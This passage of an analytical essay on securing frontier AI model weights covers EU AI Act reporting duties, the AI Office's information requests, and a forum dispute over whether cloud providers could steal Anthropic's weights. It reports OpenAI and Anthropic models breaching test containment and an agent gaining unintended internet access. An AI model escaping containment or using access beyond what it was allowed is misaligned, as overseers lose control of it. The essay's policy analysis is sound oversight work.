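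Measure 7.4 adds "any available reports" from independent security reviews. Samwald and colleagues limit this duty to what existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a contract that keeps a reviewer's findings private might keep them from the AI Office too. A signatory that had no outside evaluators test its model must explain why in the report, but the Code has no matching rule for a signatory that had no outside review of its security.

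Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or self-exfiltration, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

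The five days start when the company finds out about a theft, so a theft that nobody notices is never reported to the AI Office. Discovery can take weeks. One of OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May 2026, and the alert that led investigators to the agents came 54 days later.

The AI Office also depends on what companies write. It can evaluate a model itself, but running a model shows what it can do and very little about whether someone could copy it. To check that, the office would have to examine keys, logs and machines. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe, and weight security is only one part of that subject.

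The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whose fields include the cybersecurity of AI companies. According to the European Commission, each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. If the AI Office shows them how a company protects its weights, they can advise the office but can't tell the public what they think.

### What the public receives

A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Measure 10.2). It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. It can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its protections.

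| Information | AI Office | Public, where a summary is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of the company approving it | Summary |
| Security Goal | Full description | No specific requirement |
| Protections in place | All of them, and how they meet the goal | High-level description |
| Replaced measures | A justification for each | No specific requirement |
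| Outside security reviews | Available reports, subject to confidentiality | No specific requirement |
| Theft of weights | First report within five days | No specific requirement |

Signatories can interpret the necessity condition narrowly. A company could argue that publicly describing its security does nothing to prevent theft, and that the AI Office can assess the risk without public input. But outside experts sometimes notice problems that a company and its regulator have missed, and they can only do this if they know what the company claims. OpenAI has published a summary of its framework, so at least one major signatory hasn't adopted the narrowest interpretation.

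These rules apply only to signatories. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report, and the AI Office has to ask it for the same information.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to protect the model.

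Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission's requests to AI developers were meant above all to find out how they reduce the risk of people or AI stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received requests, and said some developers had received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The absence of a request therefore doesn't show whether a developer's security is good or bad.

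A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that one too. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would severely penalise a developer with poor security, but it wouldn't affect stolen copies.

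By October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models during tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered three topics, the first of which was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

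The panel then contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had to say whether the incidents affected the EU, what they had since changed in their safety and security practices, and describe every instance in which models had breached containment. The last question may be the most useful, because the public knows only about the cases the companies found and chose to describe. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, which gives the replies more weight than a blog post.

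Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So as of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, although *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had described the companies as under investigation in October.

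The legal dispute in these cases also matters for weight security. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over tests of unreleased models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act might also not require developers to protect models that they are still training or keep for their own use, even though these may be the models most worth stealing. The Code's security commitment does cover development before release, but it is less clear what the Commission could do to a signatory that breaks it during research.

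Outsiders have learned what the Commission is worried about, but they don't know what it has found because its requests and the companies' replies are confidential. If the Commission closes the matter without a decision, the public may never know whether the replies were satisfactory.

The AI Office has opened channels that might bring in information developers don't volunteer. Mätzler mentions tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a way for companies that build on the models to report problems. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for weight security, because an engineer who works with a developer's registry of copies can see whether it is complete, while a customer can't.

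### Scoring the documents

Scoring published documents is the most common way to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, scored eight developers this way in its 2025 index. One table in the index lists parts of the Code, including Commitment 6 and its two measures, alongside the companies' own frameworks. The table describes what each framework contains but doesn't score it.

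The comparison found that Anthropic clearly defines which attackers ASL-3 covers and which it doesn't. It describes OpenAI's safeguards as "only illustrative examples". It notes that Google DeepMind didn't specify controls for each security level because it expected the controls to "evolve substantially". It found no public safety framework from the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

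But the table is a poor guide to weight security. It puts Commitment 6 in the same row as the Code's rules on making a model behave safely, and most of that row is about the model's behaviour. The entry for OpenAI mentions security controls once, then describes refusals, classifiers and action against accounts, which protect against misuse by customers. The xAI document covered by the table states that security should stop a motivated non-state actor, but the entry for xAI doesn't mention theft, so a reader would conclude that xAI had made no such commitment.

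It is also out of date, since it covers neither Anthropic's 2026 policy, which drops the list of attackers, nor OpenAI's 2026 framework.

Even a current and more detailed index would measure developers' documents rather than their security. A developer with excellent security and a short summary would score badly, and a developer could improve its score by copying the Code's wording. The four grades used for the comparisons above have the same weakness. Scoring is still worth doing, because outsiders can hold a company only to promises it has made, and a low score gives it a reason to say more.

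### Estimating a security level

An expert could instead estimate which of RAND's security levels a company has reached. But the people with the best information work at the company or have reviewed its security, and confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from publishing an estimate. Experts who are free to publish one mostly rely on public documents.

A company's level is also easy to overestimate, because a gap in one area is enough to lower it. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that a company meets SL3 in each of four areas: software, staff, buildings and suppliers. If the four judgements are independent, the expert should be only 41% confident that the company meets SL3 overall. The judgements are probably correlated, since a company that is careful in one area tends to be careful in others, so the right figure is between 41% and 80%.

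Outsiders can draw firmer conclusions from companies' own admissions than from guesses about their controls. Anthropic's February 2026 report left well-placed insiders out of scope, but SL3 covers insiders. By its own account, then, Anthropic had not fully reached SL3, though some of its controls may have been stronger than SL3 requires.

If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer yet meets the standard for stopping states and well-placed insiders, no leading company is at SL4. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' security and has an interest in not looking worse than they do, so its claim is much weaker evidence about them than about Anthropic.

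Outsiders can't make even a rough estimate from OpenAI's framework, because it doesn't name any outside attacker. The break-in by OpenAI's own agents is more informative, because an outside attacker with a similar foothold in its systems might have got just as far. OpenAI has since strengthened those systems, so the incident is evidence only about its security in the summer of 2026.

### The dispute over cloud providers

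In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaching its own security policy. Habryka had no inside information. The argument relied on the policy, lists of the places where customers could use Claude, and general knowledge of computer security:

1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. It made exceptions for some insiders and for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.
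2. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are large companies with a motive to steal a competitor's model, so any espionage teams they have are among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. Their staff are not Anthropic's insiders in the ordinary sense of the word, and they don't fit the exception for state-level groups either.
3. Claude is available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Copies of the weights must therefore be in many of these companies' data centres.
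4. If a senior executive at one of the companies approved the theft, its team could get physical access to a machine with the weights on it. It might alter the access logs, or send a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
5. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing describes what it would take to prevent this, and most of those protections were not standard in data centres.
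6. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a group of attackers that its policy covered.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely, estimating a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year. One critic objected that the theft would be a serious crime that could send executives to prison, and that the company would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that companies under pressure sometimes commit serious crimes, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests, and that the policy promised protection against types of attacker regardless of how likely they were to attack.

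Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extended ASL-3 protection to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud provider couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that Anthropic's May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

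Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Anthropic wouldn't need an exception for cloud providers if its protections could stop one. If it does need the exception, the claim that the clouds have full ASL-3 protection is true only because ASL-3 doesn't cover this attack.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed with Clinton that the attack was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" to include people with authorised access at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. At this level of capability, he was most concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought a theft by a cloud company would add little to that threat.

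Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and none of them shared this reading. Habryka's readers had expected the exception to cover 50 to 100 people, but under Karnofsky's definition it seemed to cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber those who did.

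The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who could get access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had taken this to mean authorised access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the policy said something else. On Karnofsky's reading, a data centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to open the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic has promised to stop them. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic could stop them, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

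Another commenter challenged the claim that physical access is enough. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the hardware and software that run its cloud servers, so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found "no gaps" that would undermine this. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

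### What the argument established

Habryka showed that Anthropic's policy was unclear about an important group of attackers, which made the commitment hard for anyone to check. Two Anthropic employees defended the policy by citing its insider exception, but most outside readers didn't think the exception applied, and one of the two employees turned out to understand it differently from how it was written.

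Habryka did not show that a cloud provider could steal the weights. That claim depends on the fifth step, which rests on general experience with hardware attacks and on Anthropic's paper. The paper shows that Anthropic wanted better protection than data centres usually had, but not which protections it had already arranged with its partners. The list of cloud regions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a provider can send a customer's request to servers in another region. It still leaves little doubt that the three companies hold the weights at several sites.

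The Nitro review is good evidence of protection against a rogue employee, but Habryka was describing an attack by the company itself. Amazon designs Nitro and installs its updates, so an executive who wanted the weights might be able to have engineers change the system rather than get past it. Many people would probably have to know, which makes the attack riskier for the executive but not technically impossible. The review covers only Amazon, but Anthropic's models also run on Google's and Microsoft's machines.

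The conclusion that Anthropic was "probably" in breach was too strong. A fairer one is that Anthropic had either promised more than it could show or made an exception most readers wouldn't have noticed.

Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's protection doesn't extend to the many employees with access to the relevant systems, it is hard to see how the company could be highly protected against criminals who hack one of them. Anthropic's two-party control partly addresses this problem.

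The Code would have made the dispute over definitions much less important. A cloud provider's staff who can reach the weights would probably count as insiders under the Code's definition, so a signatory would have to include them in its Security Goal. Even if they don't count, a signatory with reason to expect an attack from them should include them among "other expected threat actors". Anthropic would have to explain to the AI Office how it stops such an attack or why it doesn't expect one, and could no longer answer Habryka by saying that the attack was out of scope.

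The dispute gave other companies an unfortunate reason to keep their commitments vague. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of a breach only because Anthropic had published a specific list of attackers. Nobody could have made the same argument against OpenAI, whose policy promised protection against "external and internal adversaries" in general. Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic's policy was probably too detailed, and three months later Anthropic published a new one without the list, though it also had other reasons for the rewrite. Critics who want specific commitments should give companies some credit for making them, even when they find a fault.

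### Secrecy as protection and as cover

Developers have good reasons to keep some security details secret. A list of unpatched systems, the threshold that sets off an alert or the names of the people who can approve access would save an attacker time. Secrecy is also useful when the defence is incomplete, because the attacker doesn't know where to look first.

Secrecy is a weak protection on its own. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker will find out how a system works, so they design systems in which only the keys have to stay secret. A foreign intelligence agency can learn about a developer's security from former employees, suppliers and its own attempts to break in. The public has none of these sources, so a company that publishes nothing may hide its security from customers and critics more effectively than from its most dangerous attackers.

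Habryka acknowledged this trade-off when Clinton declined to give details, and didn't press for them. Anthropic was right not to describe how it protects its weights inside another company's data centre. But disclosing whether it *tries* to protect them from that company would give an attacker at Amazon or Google almost nothing, and readers can't interpret the commitment without knowing. Anthropic was probably careless rather than deceptive, since Karnofsky couldn't explain the wording either, but the effect on readers was the same.

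Two questions help show whether a company is withholding information for security or to avoid scrutiny: would the information change what a competent attacker does, and would it help an outsider judge the company's claim? The speed limit on outgoing data would change what an attacker does, so the company should keep it secret. The date of the last outside security test would help an outsider without changing what an attacker does, so a company that withholds it is more likely to be protecting its reputation than its weights.

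The Code doesn't separate these motives well. Its permission to remove "sensitive commercial information" has nothing to do with stopping attackers. A company could plausibly say that a failed security test is commercially sensitive because customers might leave if they heard about it.

Habryka also mentioned, without endorsing it, an argument that poor security could have benefits. Others could steal a model to check whether it threatens them, and a company would have less reason to race ahead if a competitor could take the result. Theft is a terrible way to inspect a model, as Habryka admitted, because the inspector ends up with the model. The sensible way to get the same benefit is to let a trusted body inspect the model and its protections without taking a copy, and the AI Office could do some of this.

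### What developers could safely disclose

The most useful thing developers could add is a list of the attackers they defend against and those they don't, though they could perhaps omit the strongest states from the second group. They need to mention employees with access to the weights, cloud providers' staff and their own models, because readers will otherwise guess which group these belong to.

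It would also help if an outside reviewer graded each of the 25 objectives, for example as "met with the listed measure", "met another way" or "not yet met". An attacker would learn very little from the first two grades, but the third could reveal a weak spot. A developer could therefore publish only the number of unmet objectives in each of the Code's five groups, or wait to identify them until it has fixed the problem. If it published the number, readers might learn that two of the six objectives on stored and running weights were unmet, but not which two.

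Outside tests need a scope and a date. A few sentences would be enough:

> In March, an outside firm spent eight weeks trying to copy a decoy file from the clusters that hold our unreleased weights. The test covered our network and two data centres but not our cloud partners. The testers did not get the file. We have fixed the four serious flaws they found.

An outsider would learn from this that someone had tested the systems that matter, how hard they tried, and that the test left out the cloud partners. An attacker would learn that the company had fixed some flaws and might take a little interest in the omission, but any capable attacker would already have considered the partners.

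Developers could also publish how many people can access the weights. That number would have settled part of the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky, whose guesses differed by a factor of 20 or more. Publishing the share of copies of the weights that each main control covers would also let readers judge how much that control's exceptions matter.

The AI Office could publish, without naming companies, how many signatories include states in their Security Goals, how many have replaced confidential computing with something else, and how many have had an outside security review in the past year. Because there are only a handful of signatories, it would have to leave out any figure that would identify a company. Each developer could still see whether its security lagged behind the others', and the public would know whether the weaknesses in the published summaries are also in the full reports.
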